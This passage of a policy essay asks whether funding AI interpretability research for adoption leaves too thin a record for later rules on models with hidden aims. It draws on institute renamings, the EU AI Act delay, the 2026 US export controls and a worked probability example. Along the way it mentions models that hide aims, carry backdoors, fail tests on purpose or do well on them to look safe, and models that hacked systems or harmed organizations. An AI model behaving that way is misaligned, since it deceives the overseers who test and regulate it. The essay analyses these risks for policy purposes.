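The first step has some support. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the renaming of the American AI Safety Institute, writes that "how we describe institutions reflects how we understand their purpose". But a description can reflect a purpose without controlling it. DARPA justified AI Forge on the grounds that it would help adoption, and still asked researchers to probe models for deception. A stated reason probably matters more in a statute or an agency's founding statement, which can guide staff for years, than in the opening of an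 advocate's memo, which few people will reread.

The second step holds in theory. More than a billion people already use chatbots, so an official who thought the problem was slow public adoption could reasonably call it solved. But wide use also gives people reasons to want rules, because a fault in a popular system can hurt many more people. In June 2026, the US government forced a company to withdraw an AI model three days after its public release.

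The third step is too strong. The Federation of American Scientists memo briefly mentions scheming models and backdoors, so an official can't say that nobody raised them. A weaker, more believable version is that after five years the programme would have a lot of data on errors but only a few paragraphs on deception.

Whether the fourth step holds depends on who writes the rule. An American agency generally has to justify a new rule with evidence, so a thin record makes the rule easier for a court to strike down. Congress doesn't need such a record and can respond to a single alarming event. It may also have to act before an agency can. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create a mandatory licensing system without existing statutory authority or a new law.

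Support for rules can also come from outside any research programme. By August 2026, members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the bills as early attempts to govern the most advanced models. The think tank urged Congress to do more, citing recent incidents in which AI models hacked computer systems.

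So the worry is most serious for agency rules about dangers that haven't yet caused a public incident. Hidden aims are mostly still in that category.

### What the adoption documents leave open

None of the three main documents calls for a mandatory search for hidden aims, but some of their authors could call for one later more easily than others.

Amodei opposes mandating interpretability tests for now because nobody knows what to require. But he expects interpretability tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models. Once companies have a standard test, his objection would no longer apply, and a law could require that test.

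The disclosure rule Amodei wants in the meantime would provide some of the information missing from the record. He hopes it would show which companies were behaving more responsibly. A regulator could later use the same disclosures to see what the best companies already do and require it of the rest.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing, which could be a slower path to rules based on risk. An agency that could score systems for interpretability could also set a minimum score for its own high-stakes purchases, and legislators could later extend that minimum to hospitals or banks.

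A purchasing preference affects only companies that want to sell to the government, so a developer could still sell a dangerous model to other customers or keep it for internal use. The score might also measure the wrong thing, since a system can come with excellent explanations of its ordinary decisions and still have a hidden aim.

The adoption memo doesn't seem to have stopped the Federation of American Scientists from addressing safety directly. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to take high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. But this is only mild evidence about what an individual advocate could do, because a think tank that publishes many people's proposals isn't tied to any one of them.

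AE Studio would have the most difficulty, because it wants no penalty for companies that ignore alignment methods. Its one requirement, the reserved share of federally supported computing power, would support research but wouldn't make developers check a model before releasing it.

The larger obstacle to later risk-based rules is the claim that alignment has a negative tax, meaning that it earns a company more than it costs. A government needs to mandate a safety measure only when the measure costs a company more than it earns. A senator who has accepted that alignment pays for itself will find it odd if advocates later ask to make it compulsory.

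AE Studio concedes that "no one claims every alignment technique" will have a negative tax. Advocates who borrow its pitch should keep that qualification. A search for hidden aims is likely to be one of the exceptions, because it costs money, delays the release and may reveal a reason not to sell the model.

### The British and American institutes

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives national security and crime as the main reasons for renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its examples include chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government also expected the institute to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". That is an adoption argument, so if the worry is right, the institute's work on severe risks should shrink.

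The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle (2025) later told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. A minister would probably say so either way, but the institute's work since then mostly supports his claim. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before release and has put more than £15 million into research grants. It also ran the 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real organizations.

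The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech as topics because the government announced that it would, not because staff slowly lost interest. Kraus reported in August 2025 that Britain was still delaying AI legislation. Those delays started before the institute was renamed, so the new name can't have caused them.

The American renaming fits the worry better. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would help industry develop voluntary standards and make voluntary testing agreements with developers.

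The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told CAISI to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but mentioned this only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. A hidden aim in an American model is hard to demonstrate and doesn't come from an adversary, so neither duty clearly covers it. Staff who wanted to look for one could still cite a more general line about finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

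Some advocates were more hopeful about the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That was fair, at least for testing for weapons risks.

The American example can't show that renaming the institute weakened the case for rules, because the administration already opposed most AI regulation when it chose the new name. That opposition explains both the name and the voluntary standards. A government that renamed its institute without changing its view of risk would be a better test. Britain comes closer to that, and its institute kept working on severe risks.

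### The European delay

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and imposes the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems used in hiring or lending. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The duties had been due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

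The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 and presented it as part of a package to simplify digital rules and save businesses money. It also gave the reason that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. Kraus reports that Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause in the Act's rollout and that the Trump administration had lobbied against implementing it.

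This shows that concern for competitiveness can delay rules based on risk. But these rules already had a record of arguments about risk behind them, since Europe had spent years debating AI's dangers and had written its conclusions into the Act. If anything, the delay counts against a hope behind the worry, that arguing about risk early and often will make rules secure. European officials had accepted the risk argument and still postponed the duties.

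Lawmakers didn't repeal the rules, though, and the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The victims of those apps are easy to identify and the harm is easy to understand, neither of which is true when an AI system has a hidden aim.

### The export controls of June 2026

The best evidence against the worry comes from the United States. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The order expressly didn't authorize mandatory licensing. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5. Only a limited group could use Mythos 5 itself because of its hacking abilities.

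Administration officials say experts at Amazon then found a way around Fable's restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic took both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

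The department lifted the controls at the end of the month. By then, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

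An administration that had promised to keep government out of AI companies' way made one of them withdraw its best models. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the administration's general approach, describes it in nearly the same terms. If officials who constantly emphasize innovation can do this within days of learning about a danger, their earlier reasons for funding research can't constrain them much.

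But the danger in this case was hacking, which had been on CAISI's list of demonstrable risks for a year and had since been demonstrated. Hidden aims are not on that list, and nobody has demonstrated one. The government also treated the problem as one of foreigners getting access to a powerful tool, which fits a policy of staying ahead of rivals. A model that secretly worked against its users would be just as dangerous when Americans used it, so export controls would be poorly suited to the problem.

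The government's motives are also in dispute. An official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. The Center for American Progress thinks the action may have been legitimate but notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. If the controls were partly retaliation, they are weaker evidence of how the administration would treat a danger in another company's model.

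The episode didn't produce a rule either. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, and the public doesn't know, among other things, which models it covers (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). At the end of September, the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

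Anthropic's complaint about the order is relevant to advocates who want more permanent rules. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". An official can quickly withdraw a model with little documented evidence, but a fair process requires someone to have collected the facts beforehand.

### Methods, standards and trained people

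The main reply to the worry is that regulators can use interpretability work whatever reason a legislature had for funding it. They need methods for measuring a danger, standards for what counts as an adequate test, and people who can run one. If an army funds a tool for finding backdoors because it wants dependable drones, a safety regulator can use the tool ten years later for reasons unrelated to drones.

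The European delay strengthens this reply. If missing standards helped push back the high-risk duties, research that produces standards sooner could bring other rules forward. Amodei's objection to mandatory tests is similar. In both cases, people who accept that AI can be dangerous are waiting for better technical work, which the adoption argument can help fund.

The June executive order is another example. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) describes it as the "scaffolding" for a workable regulatory system that the president then failed to make mandatory. A later Congress could make voluntary testing compulsory more easily than it could set up a testing system from nothing.

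But having this capacity doesn't make officials willing to use it. They can also cite a voluntary testing programme as proof that they don't need a compulsory one, particularly if the voluntary tests haven't found anything bad.

Skills and tools are also less general than the reply assumes. People who measure a model's hacking ability learn to give it hard tasks and count its successes. That is poor preparation for finding an aim the model is trying to hide, because such a model might fail the tasks on purpose. A standard for clear explanations wouldn't help much either. The reply is strongest when the research funded for adoption uses the methods the later rule would need, as with searches for backdoors.

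### A rule about hidden aims

Suppose that in 2029 a regulator proposes that developers search every highly capable model for hidden aims before release and report what they find. By then, the government has funded an interpretability programme for four years, solely to improve reliability. That programme's files would contain some of the evidence the regulator needs.

| What the regulator needs to know | What the reliability programme's files would show |
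| --- | --- |
| What it costs to run the tools on a large model | A good estimate |
| Whether enough people can do the work | A good estimate |
| Whether a suspicious failure had an innocent cause | Many worked examples |
| How often the tools find a planted aim | Nothing, unless the programme had paid for contests or backdoor searches |
| How often the tools raise a false alarm | Perhaps a rate for ordinary faults, but not for hidden aims |
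| Whether ordinary testing misses hidden aims | Very little, since ordinary testing was how the programme measured success |
| How much harm a hidden aim could do | Nothing |
| Whether companies would search without a rule | Possibly misleading evidence that they would, because reliability sells |

The rows on cost and staff matter because companies often fight a rule by calling it expensive or unworkable. But the files would contain almost nothing about why the rule was necessary.

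Gains in reliability might even make a rule based on risk look unnecessary. A developer could point to four years of falling error rates and ask what problem remained. But a model with a hidden aim would try to do well on tests, so a good score is weak evidence that the model has no such aim.

Some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim. Of those models, 90% pass a demanding reliability test, and 95% of the others pass it too. The chance that a model that passes has a hidden aim is:

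(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 9.5%

Before the test it was 10%, so passing has told the regulator almost nothing.

Now suppose the developer searches the model with a tool that finds 15% of hidden aims and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean models. The 15% is about the best that Anthropic's AI auditor managed with natural language autoencoders. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls only from 10% to 8.7%, so the rule would do little to certify models as safe. But if the search reports an aim, the chance rises to 62.5%, which any regulator would want to know before the release.

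That figure depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the tool wrongly flagged 10% of clean models instead of 1%, the same report would mean only a 14% chance of a hidden aim, and developers could fairly complain that the rule delayed good products for nothing. The regulator would need a reliable estimate of that rate before writing the rule. An agency that looks for backdoors in foreign models has a reason to produce one, unlike a programme that counts customers' errors, and could do so by running its tools on many models in which nobody had planted anything.
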